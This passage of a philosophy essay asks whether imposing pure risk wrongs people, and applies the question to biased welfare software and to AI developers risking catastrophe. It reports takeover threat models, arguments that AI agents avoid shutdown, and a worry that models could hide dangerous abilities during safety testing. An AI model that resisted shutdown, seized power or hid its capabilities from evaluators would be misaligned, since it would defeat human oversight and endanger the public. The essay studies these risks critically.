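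They also admit that domination doesn't explain why it would be wrong to play roulette on a baby or a sleeping dog, since neither has the kind of independence that a master takes away. They suggest that different risks may be wrong for different reasons. The condition about impunity raises another doubt, because the housemate probably didn't have impunity. Anyone who found out would have called the police, yet an arrest the next morning wouldn't make the game any less of a wrong to the sleeper. Domination seems to add to the wrong of many risks, especially those that companies impose on the public, but it doesn't seem to be what makes roulette wrong.

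### Why a right against risk seems to forbid ordinary life

Each of the five accounts needs a further judgement about which risks are acceptable before it can imply that the careful driver wrongs no one. The difficulty is general. Suppose people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm. Then your neighbour has a right that you not make toast, because there is a chance, perhaps one in several billion, that you will start a fire in which your neighbour dies. Nearly everything people do, including driving an ambulance and cooking for a sick friend, carries some such chance, so nearly everything would violate somebody's rights. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

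Smith argues against the view that people have a right only against risks above a certain probability. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. The housemate now puts a single bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the sleeper. Her chance of dying is one in 600,000, so on this view the housemate has respected her rights. But it would still be permissible to use force to stop the game, and no amount of fun would excuse playing it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the housemate can always add enough revolvers to bring the risk below it.

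The other problem, which Smith takes from David McCarthy, is that a threshold would let a polluter avoid violating anyone's rights by spreading a poison widely enough. Suppose a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into the pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between the two, he violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river, even though using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

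A threshold gives an even stranger result for extinction. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. If that risk is below the threshold for each person, the experiment infringes nobody's rights, although the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

McCarthy's own solution is to keep the right against every risk but to deny that rights are absolute. Suppose you will die unless you take medicine from a stranger's cupboard, and there is no time to ask. You may take it, even though doing so infringes the stranger's property right. Similarly, you may make toast even though it infringes your neighbours' rights. This view handles the river case well, because dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes only one.

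If you take the medicine, you presumably have to pay for it. The idea that people who permissibly infringe a right owe compensation is popular, though *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against it. The idea is hard to apply to pure risk. At the American government's figure of about $10 million per life saved, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth one cent. If you owe this to each neighbour whenever you make toast, you are permitted to make it, but keeping track of the payments will still paralyse you. If instead you pay only when a fire breaks out, the neighbours get nothing in the usual case, where you infringe their rights without harming them. A promise to pay afterwards is also worth little when the risk is of death, because nobody can compensate the dead, and worth nothing when the risk is of extinction.

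Smith also objects that the right McCarthy defends can't amount to much if wanting toast rather than bread is enough to outweigh it. Moreover, if making toast and playing roulette both infringe the right, something else must explain why only making toast is permissible. McCarthy's explanation is that the roulette player intends to impose the risk. But suppose your toaster is broken and someone offers you a slice of toast if you will play the 100,000-revolver game on a sleeper. You would be playing only to get the toast, with no wish to endanger anyone, but that would be hardly any better than playing for the thrill. Conversely, someone who makes toast purely in the hope of burning down the house next door has a nasty character, but it would be absurd to break their fingers to stop them.

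### Balancing the right against other people's freedom

Steigleder argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of significant harm without sufficient reason. They also have a right, within limits, to do things that carry risks for others, because a ban on all such actions would wrong them too. When these rights conflict, the presumption favours the people at risk, because only the person who acts can decide whether to go ahead.

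People may generally impose a risk if the harm is unlikely and would be mild, or if they could fully make up for it. For example, you may drink coffee over a borrowed book if you take care and can afford to replace it, but not if it is a signed first edition. People may also impose a risk of killing someone if they control the risk well enough to be sufficiently certain that they won't kill anyone. This allows careful driving but not drunk driving, even in the same car on the same road, and certainly not Russian roulette, where the point is to leave the outcome to chance.

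All other risks are forbidden unless there is a special justification. The people at risk might consent, or the action might protect someone's more important right. A whole social practice can also be justified if it leaves each person's rights better protected than they would be otherwise, and if the community supports the people it harms. Steigleder counts risks of catastrophe among these forbidden risks even when they look controllable, and thinks it may be right to do too much rather than too little to reduce them.

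This approach handles ordinary life more sensibly than asking people to pay a cent for every slice of toast, but it depends heavily on the idea of control. In a country with millions of careful drivers, some will kill a pedestrian because a tyre bursts or they suddenly faint. Each of them was sufficiently certain that nothing would happen, where "sufficiently" seems to mean that the probability of harm was low enough. If so, the approach again relies on a probability threshold and faces the problem of the 100,000 revolvers, unless control means something other than good odds.

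### Judging risk by what would be normal

Smith tries to supply such an alternative by redefining "risk". If you heard that a man had died in a fire because his neighbour made toast, you would want an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a reason nobody put the fire out. If you heard instead that he died because someone played roulette on him, you would need no such explanation, however many revolvers there were. The bullet had to be somewhere, and it was no stranger for it to be in that chamber than in any other. Likewise, nobody needs a special explanation of why a particular set of lottery numbers came up, although the odds against it were enormous.

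On this account, the risk that an action will harm someone depends on how abnormal the harm would be. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs explaining by something besides the action, however often it happens. Smith ranks the possible ways things might go, giving the most normal ones a rank of zero. Some of the most normal ways for the game to go end in the sleeper's death, so that death has an abnormality of zero. The neighbour's death is much more abnormal, because several things must go wrong first. People have a right that others not act in ways that would harm them, unless the harm would be sufficiently abnormal. Playing roulette therefore infringes this right however many revolvers there are, while making toast doesn't.

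The proposal also changes the conclusion about the river case. If the amount of poison that reaches each person varies, and the larger amounts are harmful, then anyone's illness would be a normal outcome, so dumping the chemical infringes a million rights, as McCarthy wanted. A polluter also can't avoid infringing rights by spreading the risk. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to fall ill, it must be normal for some particular person to fall ill, and that person's rights are infringed.

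Smith tentatively explains why people have a right against this sort of risk in particular by appealing to responsibility. If making toast leads to a fatal fire, part of the responsibility lies with things outside your control, such as the wiring, but if you shoot someone in Russian roulette, you are fully responsible, even if you expected the gun not to fire.

In the hardest case, the river is on private land behind a high fence, and trespassers face prosecution. Anyone who falls ill must have climbed the fence, which does need explaining, so dumping the chemical may infringe nobody's rights. But suppose so many people live downstream that the chance of at least one illness is still 63%. Smith accepts that, as far as rights go, the river may then be a better choice than the pond, where the chance of harm is only one in a thousand. On Smith's view, those who find this unacceptable should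 explain why by appealing to something other than individual rights. The result is awkward, because a polluter who knows that some trespassing teenager will probably fall ill can hardly say that the illness came as a surprise. Smith allows that people might have a second right, against high probabilities of harm, but that wouldn't help here, because the probability for each person is tiny.

On this account, an AI risk should be judged by how much would have to go wrong before a catastrophe happened. If it would take a theft, a broken safeguard and several ignored alarms, the risk would be like that of the fire. If a developer released a powerful system without being able to predict what it would do, a disaster might need no more explanation than the bullet being in the chamber, even if the odds were low.

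### Biased software as an imposed risk

Biased systems also impose risks, so people who worry about bias have a reason to take pure risk seriously. (This comparison is inferred from the accounts above and does not appear in them.) In the earlier example, welfare software falsely accuses 6% of honest immigrant claimants and 3% of other honest claimants. Suppose Amina is an immigrant who claims honestly, and the software never flags her. Because she is an immigrant, she has twice the chance of losing her income that other honest claimants have, and she never learns of it. If the office wrongs her, it does so by imposing a pure risk.

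Even if only the people whom the software flags have a complaint, their complaints also involve chance. Suppose that, without the bias, the software would have accused three of every 100 honest immigrant claimants instead of six. Then about half of the honest immigrants it accuses would have been accused anyway, and nobody can tell which half. All of them can complain of the error. If all of them can also complain of the bias, as most critics of such software would surely say, that complaint can't be that the bias caused the accusation. The natural alternative is that the bias raised their chance of being accused.

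Several of the accounts support Amina's complaint. She had no control over the software, and she was entitled to expect the office to test it. By Smith's standard, a false accusation would have been a normal outcome for her, because software with a 6% error rate makes such mistakes routinely. Steigleder discusses a similar risk in criminal courts, which will sometimes convict an innocent person whatever they do. The need to protect people's rights justifies that risk, but only if the courts take precautions to keep such errors rare. A welfare office that never checks how often its software is wrong about immigrants has not taken comparable precautions.

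The office probably wronged Amina partly by counting her background against her, which helps explain why bias seems worse than carelessness. A critic could say that this was the only wrong, and that the risk had nothing to do with it. But suppose the office skipped a cheap test and so doubled everyone's chance of a false accusation. It would have discriminated against nobody, yet the people it didn't falsely accuse could still object that it had risked their income. The critic could also hold that the office wrongs nobody until it accuses them. That is consistent, but it implies that the housemate didn't wrong the sleeper.

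The two kinds of risk still differ, because software that scores 1,000 honest immigrant claimants will almost certainly accuse some of them falsely, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. But a five-in-six chance that nobody dies doesn't excuse the housemate who plays roulette with one revolver. So anyone who thinks the office wronged Amina can't dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe merely because no catastrophe has happened. They would have to argue that the chance is too remote, that developers have taken enough care, or that the people exposed have agreed to the risk or gain enough from it.

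## Whether AI developers wrong the public by risking catastrophe

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects you to refuse, and compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

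Häggström notes three differences between the taxi driver and Altman. Nobody knows how likely a new AI model is to cause a catastrophe. The possible benefit and the possible loss are both vastly larger than in the taxi case. And the driver asks the passengers for permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation than the driver to hold back. The lack of permission clearly does. The larger stakes might not, because the taxi passengers stand to gain almost nothing from the jump, and a larger benefit might justify the risk. For example, you might tell the driver to jump if a relative were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal.

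OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't settle the matter, any more than the empty chamber excused the housemate who played roulette on the sleeper. The charge against developers has four premises:

- They knowingly raise the chance of a catastrophe.
- The risk is higher than people should have to tolerate.
- The people exposed to it haven't agreed to it and can't opt out.
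- Nothing adequately justifies imposing it.

If all four are true, developers wrong the public now, whether or not disaster comes. Holding back would then be a duty of justice for them, and classing it as beneficence, as in the argument for putting AI bias first, would be a mistake.

### What developers believe

Häggström rules out ignorance as an excuse, because the heads of the leading companies have talked about the danger for years. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Their staff have since been blunter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill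 all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply that Coxon was right, that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are, according to Fortune (2026).

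People can knowingly impose a risk without being sure of its size, as when someone fires a pistol that is probably unloaded. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, though in their report they called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström finds similar wording in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research, but released it anyway.

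However, the developers' fears mostly concern systems they haven't built yet. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about later ones that might improve themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. The charge of wronging the public therefore applies less to selling today's chatbot than to continuing to work towards systems that the company itself considers dangerous.

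### How large the risk is

The highest recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that humans make now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. On a podcast a week after the lectures, speaking in a personal capacity, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board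 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

These figures are further apart than they look, because Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1% a year, a tenth of Christiano's figure. Part of the gap arises because Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which might leave many people alive, while Hubinger's is for extinction. But much of it is disagreement between two well-informed people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* describes an interview in which Hinton gave 20% over twenty years and admitted that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

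Older estimates were lower. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median of 5%, and a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting world events) estimated 0.38%. AI has advanced a lot since then, so these numbers are out of date, but the gap between the groups should make us cautious about relying on the laboratories' own staff. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to go into safety work. But Coxon says executives tone down their fears in public.

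The philosopher David Thorstad doubts one of the main arguments behind the high estimates. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system with the wrong goals would try to take power from us. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that something can be useful to you even if you wouldn't do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, though money would help with many goals. To support the prediction of catastrophe, one has to show that many AI systems would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity.

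Thorstad grants that training often goes wrong in small ways. A system rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head, and one trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems, and language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can describe what people think is right, and a dangerous system might be able to do the same.

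Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states, each of which has a reward. They proved that, for most ways of distributing the rewards, the agent does better by keeping its options open. Being shut down leaves it with only one option, so most agents in the model would avoid it. For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If you shuffle the rewards at random, shutdown gets the highest one only one time in ten.

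Thorstad objects that developers don't shuffle rewards at random. A person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values a decent person places on these acts would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became one. The theorem's result also depends on how we describe shutdown. If engineers replaced shutdown with a large network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents would choose to count sheep.

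These are good objections to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but they don't show that catastrophe is unlikely, and they don't apply to the danger of people using AI to make a pathogen. Thorstad says public concern about AI catastrophe needs a correspondingly strong argument. That may be a fair demand of someone who wants public money for a laboratory, but when a company is deciding whether to put other people's lives at risk, it seems wrong to make those people prove the danger. Häggström says developers should have to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small.

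Developers test for dangerous abilities. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Häggström takes as typical, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated a model from low to critical in each area, and the highest rating determined whether it could release the model. Häggström raises three problems. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model may meet in use. A sufficiently clever model could hide its abilities during testing, so the tests are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy. Staff also have to run a model to test it, which is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

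Häggström goes too far in concluding that this sort of testing is, strictly speaking, useless. A test can still catch a model that doesn't hide its abilities, and a bad result is a good reason not to release a model. But a good result isn't enough to justify release, because the model may be hiding its abilities. Häggström puts the risk above 10%. Even if that is a hundred times too high and the true figure is 0.1%, the expected death toll would be eight million.

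### What level of risk is tolerable

No one can avoid imposing some risk of catastrophe. Häggström points out that even crossing the street might cause one, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War in 1914. If GPT-5 had a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, nobody should worry about it. If the chance were one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000. Häggström considers this very serious but not decisive, since decision theorists still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Häggström also leaves future generations out of the case against developers, calling them an impractical detour when AI threatens people alive now. This suits a charge of injustice, because complaints on behalf of living people are the least disputed.

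The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction we would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, arguing that other things also threaten to wipe us out and that AI might save us from them. Suppose other dangers give humanity a 5% chance of extinction this century, and AI would cut this to 2% while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would be about 4%, so we would be slightly safer with AI. If AI added 10% instead, the total would be nearly 12%.

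Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If Altman may release GPT-5 at a 2% risk, the same presumably goes for GPT-6, GPT-7, and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 82% after ten releases and falls below 50% at the 35th. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release's risk could be only about one in 1,700. The companies would also have to divide the 2% among themselves, and nobody can make them do so.

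The risks from different releases may not be independent. If Hubinger is right, most releases are fairly safe and the danger lies mainly in some future system that can improve itself. A risk limit of 2% per release might then block the dangerous one. But nobody knows which release that will be, and Häggström thinks the sensible course is to assume it will be the next one.

Even if we apply it to AI development as a whole, a Faust parameter is personal. Aaronson's willingness to run a 2% risk doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on someone who would accept only 0.01%. A 2% risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody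 would accept that risk, and airline passengers can at least decide not to fly. If Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, the risk from AI is five times what even Aaronson would accept. A sceptic would have to show that the estimate is too high by a factor of hundreds or thousands to bring the risk within a more ordinary limit.

### Who could agree to the risk

The passengers in the taxi can say no, and a doctor needs a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. But Häggström reports a difficulty that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised about extending this rule to large projects. If every resident of a town of 10,000 people could veto a railway through it, a single refusal would stop the railway, and the same rule would stop nearly every project that affects many people. If a majority were enough, those who voted against the railway would have to live with the trains anyway.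 Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent, because individuals would have no right to opt out.

Häggström accepts that individual consent won't work here, but argues that developers still need collective consent from the population. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and Häggström saw no such elections in 2025. The need for consent doesn't depend entirely on the risk of extinction, since even if developers succeeded, their project would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

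AI risk was a much bigger political issue by the autumn of 2026. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, the architect of the Trump administration's hands-off policy, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down if he wanted to, without pretending he needed permission. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) covers both responses. In November, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, noted that members of the incoming Congress wanted regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto.

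When elected politicians decline to ban AI development, they don't thereby agree to a 10% chance of everyone's death, although a developer could argue that they have considered the danger and let the work continue, which is as much consent as most industries get. Johnson's view was that companies must make AI safe, which gives them no licence to make it dangerous. It would be different if a legislature had set a maximum risk and licensed companies that stayed below it. Voters would then be accepting a danger for themselves as well as for the minority who voted against it. Even so, Americans are only about 4% of the people exposed, which is one reason to want the binding international agreements that Häggström calls for.

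Developers can't make up for the public's missing consent by thinking carefully about what is best for humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical commentary, claims that developers' moral views are far from typical, citing a researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior to us. That estimate is only one person's guess, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Developers would need consent even if they shared the public's views, just as a taxi driver with exactly your attitude to risk still has to ask before putting you in danger.

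### What developers asked for in 2026

Developers' own requests to be slowed down are some of the strongest support for the charge. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

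This request didn't commit anybody to slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes its purpose as being able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. Dean Ball, who signed, said most signatories Ball knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

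Amodei went further in September, proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and these embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limit the pace of the most advanced AI development in general.

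One speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the period might grow. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay was a real precaution, but the number of problems suggests that the company had left a lot undone while it was moving faster.

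Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Scientific American reported a more cynical reading of Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, that such warnings are a business strategy and the company keeps racing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that by December the new proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

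It is reasonable to suspect that AI developers who call for regulation are serving their own interests. Large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a slowdown may help whoever is ahead stay ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the developers to write the rules. But the danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that protects people, as seat belt makers do when the law requires seat belts. A developer that asks for a law must also still meet its own duty, so if Amodei is right that safety requires waiting 60 days, Anthropic needs some justification for waiting 14.

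### Large benefits and the cost of delay

Amodei says he went into AI hoping it would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases, and he expects great gains in science and in reducing poverty. Unlike the five minutes in the taxi, these benefits are worth some risk, and many of those exposed to the risk would share in them.

The benefits can justify imposing the risk only if they are good enough for each person exposed, not just large in total. An 80-year-old man with a fatal cancer might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. A healthy ten-year-old girl has far more to lose and much less to gain from having the cure this year instead of in five years. The American government values a life at $10 million when assessing small risks. At that rate, a 10% chance of death is equivalent to a loss of $1 million for each person, and most people would probably want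 more than that to accept so large a risk. The developer would also have to show that people couldn't get the same benefits more safely, for example from existing models or a slower programme.

A slower programme has victims too. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 20 million deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.25% chance of killing everyone. So a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation, four times as many as it lost. If it lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would lose more lives than it saved. Counting years of life instead of lives would strengthen the case for delay, because many of those who die in any given year are old. Someone who opposes delay because of these deaths therefore has to show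 that the extra time would do very little for safety, which is hard to believe of a company that found 18,000 security problems in a few weeks.

A developer who waits fails to save people from cancer, whereas one who goes ahead may kill people who were in no danger from it. On most of the accounts of justice discussed earlier, the second group has the stronger complaint. A developer who cites the benefits as a defence is in effect claiming that beneficence outweighs justice, so anyone who thinks justice comes first should be slow to accept that defence. The exception is Aaronson's hope that AI will protect us from other causes of extinction, because the same people would then bear the new risk and escape the old one.

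### Rivals who would build it anyway

Developers often say that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same systems. Häggström thinks this explains their behaviour, along with commercial incentives, confidence that they can handle the problem, and each company's belief that humanity will be safer if that company builds them first. But this doesn't excuse them, just as a contract killer can't defend himself by saying, even truthfully, that another killer would have taken the job.

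The defence is stronger when the rival would do something worse. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. This justifies continuing only if such states would otherwise build it, they would be more dangerous with it, and racing keeps it from them. Häggström questions the second condition, at least for extinction, because China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world. They might still use AI to entrench their rule, which is a serious but different worry.

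Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company's security is that weak, its rivals may get any improvements it makes. He therefore wants the laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

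Domestic rivals may be easier to stop than each company suggests. Elon Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf, although Scientific American quoted a sceptic who was sure that Musk would never slow down. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If so, neither company can justify continuing just by citing competition from the other. Each would have to show that it had offered to stop if the other did, on terms both could check.

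### A careful developer who lowers the total risk

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI systems, so he objects to comparing AI development with rolling dice that have fixed odds. He founded Anthropic in the belief that a careful company could make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "race to the top". Such a company could publish safety methods for others to use. It could also attract good staff, and rivals competing for them would have to copy its practices. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

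If he is right, this is the best of the defences. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 12% without Anthropic. Anthropic's presence makes the other companies more careful, which lowers the risk from them to 8%, while its own models add 2%. The total is about 10%, so the company makes everybody on Earth safer. People could hardly complain that it had left them worse off, and many would have agreed to its founding if asked.

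It is hard to know whether the real numbers look like this. If Anthropic's presence sped up the race and its models added 5% instead of 2%, the total would be nearly 13% and the defence would fail. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Häggström notes that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the good of humanity, but OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each group could tell itself that it was lowering the risk, and the result was four companies racing instead of one. A developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether its existence makes people safer, which is a good reason to let in outside evaluators. Amodei also says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, but the head of its alignment research says the company has no plan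 yet for building superintelligence safely.

A developer that lowers the total risk might still wrong the public. Suppose a man finds a woman's housemate about to shoot at her while she sleeps, using a revolver with three of its six chambers loaded. He takes the revolver, removes two of the bullets, spins the cylinder and fires at her himself. He has cut her chance of being shot from one in two to one in six, but he has still wronged her, because he could have put the gun down. Anthropic could reply that it can't stop other companies from building advanced models, and that it has to build them itself to influence those companies. It would then have to show that it couldn't have protected people as well by studying other companies' models or by staying a step behind the leaders. Amodei thinks the race to the top works best for a company at the front, but he accepts in a footnote that it still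 works to some extent for one that isn't leading.

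## Whether justice outweighs beneficence

Even if AI developers wrong the public by risking catastrophe, a government that builds no advanced AI may wrong nobody by declining to pay for safety research. Its only reason to fund the laboratory in the opening example might be one of beneficence. The argument for putting AI bias first would then depend on premise 3, that duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence. We can test that premise on its own by assuming that premise 2 is true and that nobody has a right to protection from an AI catastrophe.

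According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, we think the injustice of a law or policy is a strong, maybe even conclusive, reason to reject it. But a strong reason can be outweighed by a stronger one, unlike a conclusive reason, so premise 3 could mean several things.

### Three readings of priority

With its 50 million euros, the government can either save 8,000 lives in expectation by funding the laboratory or compensate 20,000 wrongly accused families. If we crudely assume that compensating 100 families does as much good as saving one life, compensating all of them is worth 200 lives. The good done by meeting the duty of justice, *J*, is then 200, and the good expected from beneficence, *B*, is 8,000.

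| Reading | Rule | Choice when *J* = 200 and *B* = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Meet the duty of justice, however large *B* is | Compensate the families |
| Priority up to a threshold of disaster | Meet the duty of justice unless *B* is at least *T* | If *T* is 1 million, compensate the families |
| Extra weight | Meet the duty of justice if *w* × *J* is greater than *B* | If *w* is 10, fund the laboratory; if *w* is 50, compensate the families |

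The absolute rule would favour the families even if the laboratory were certain to save everyone on Earth. The threshold rule puts them first only because 8,000 expected deaths fall well short of a million. Under the extra-weight rule, the answer changes when *w* reaches 40, so knowing only that justice has extra weight isn't enough for the government to decide.

### Rawls on the first virtue

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* opens with the best-known statement of the absolute reading. Rawls writes that we must reform or abolish unjust institutions however efficient they are. Each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole can't override, and an injustice is tolerable only when it is necessary to avoid a greater injustice. Taken literally, this would forbid the government to leave one family unpaid to deflect an asteroid, because an asteroid strike isn't an injustice.

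Rawls says that his claims about justice seem to express our intuitive conviction that justice comes first, but adds, "No doubt they are expressed too strongly." He then sets out to discover whether they, or others like them, are sound.

He imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own class, wealth or talents. He thinks none of them would agree to lasting losses for some merely to increase the total of everyone's advantages, since any of them might turn out to be a loser. They would instead choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone benefits and the better positions are open to all. The first principle has strict priority, so a society may not trade some of its members' basic liberties for higher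 incomes.

This strict priority holds between two parts of justice, so it doesn't show that justice as a whole comes before saving lives. Rawls also says his principles are for society's basic institutions and don't cover the distribution of particular goods to known people, which is roughly what a government does when it decides whether to pay 20,000 named families this year. People who didn't know their own place in society would worry about dying in a catastrophe as well as about being falsely accused, so they might want to spend something on the laboratory.

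Rawls's argument supports the families' complaint about discrimination more strongly than their complaint about money. A state that investigates people more readily because of their ethnicity arguably denies them equal citizenship, which the principle of equal liberty protects. Income falls under his second principle, which ranks below equal liberty.

### Rights as side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick starts from the idea that what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a state. He thinks rights are side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, however good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains this with a case in which a killer is about to murder three people, and a bystander can stop him only by murdering a fourth. If the bystander's goal were to minimise murders, he should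 kill the fourth person. Nozick thinks he may not, because that person's right limits what the bystander himself may do.

Nozick's reason is that people are separate. You can sensibly put up with a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because you both suffer the pain and get the benefit. Society isn't one large person whose losses are made up for by gains elsewhere. If officials make the families bear a loss so that other people will be safer, the families don't get the benefit, and talk of "the overall good" conceals this.

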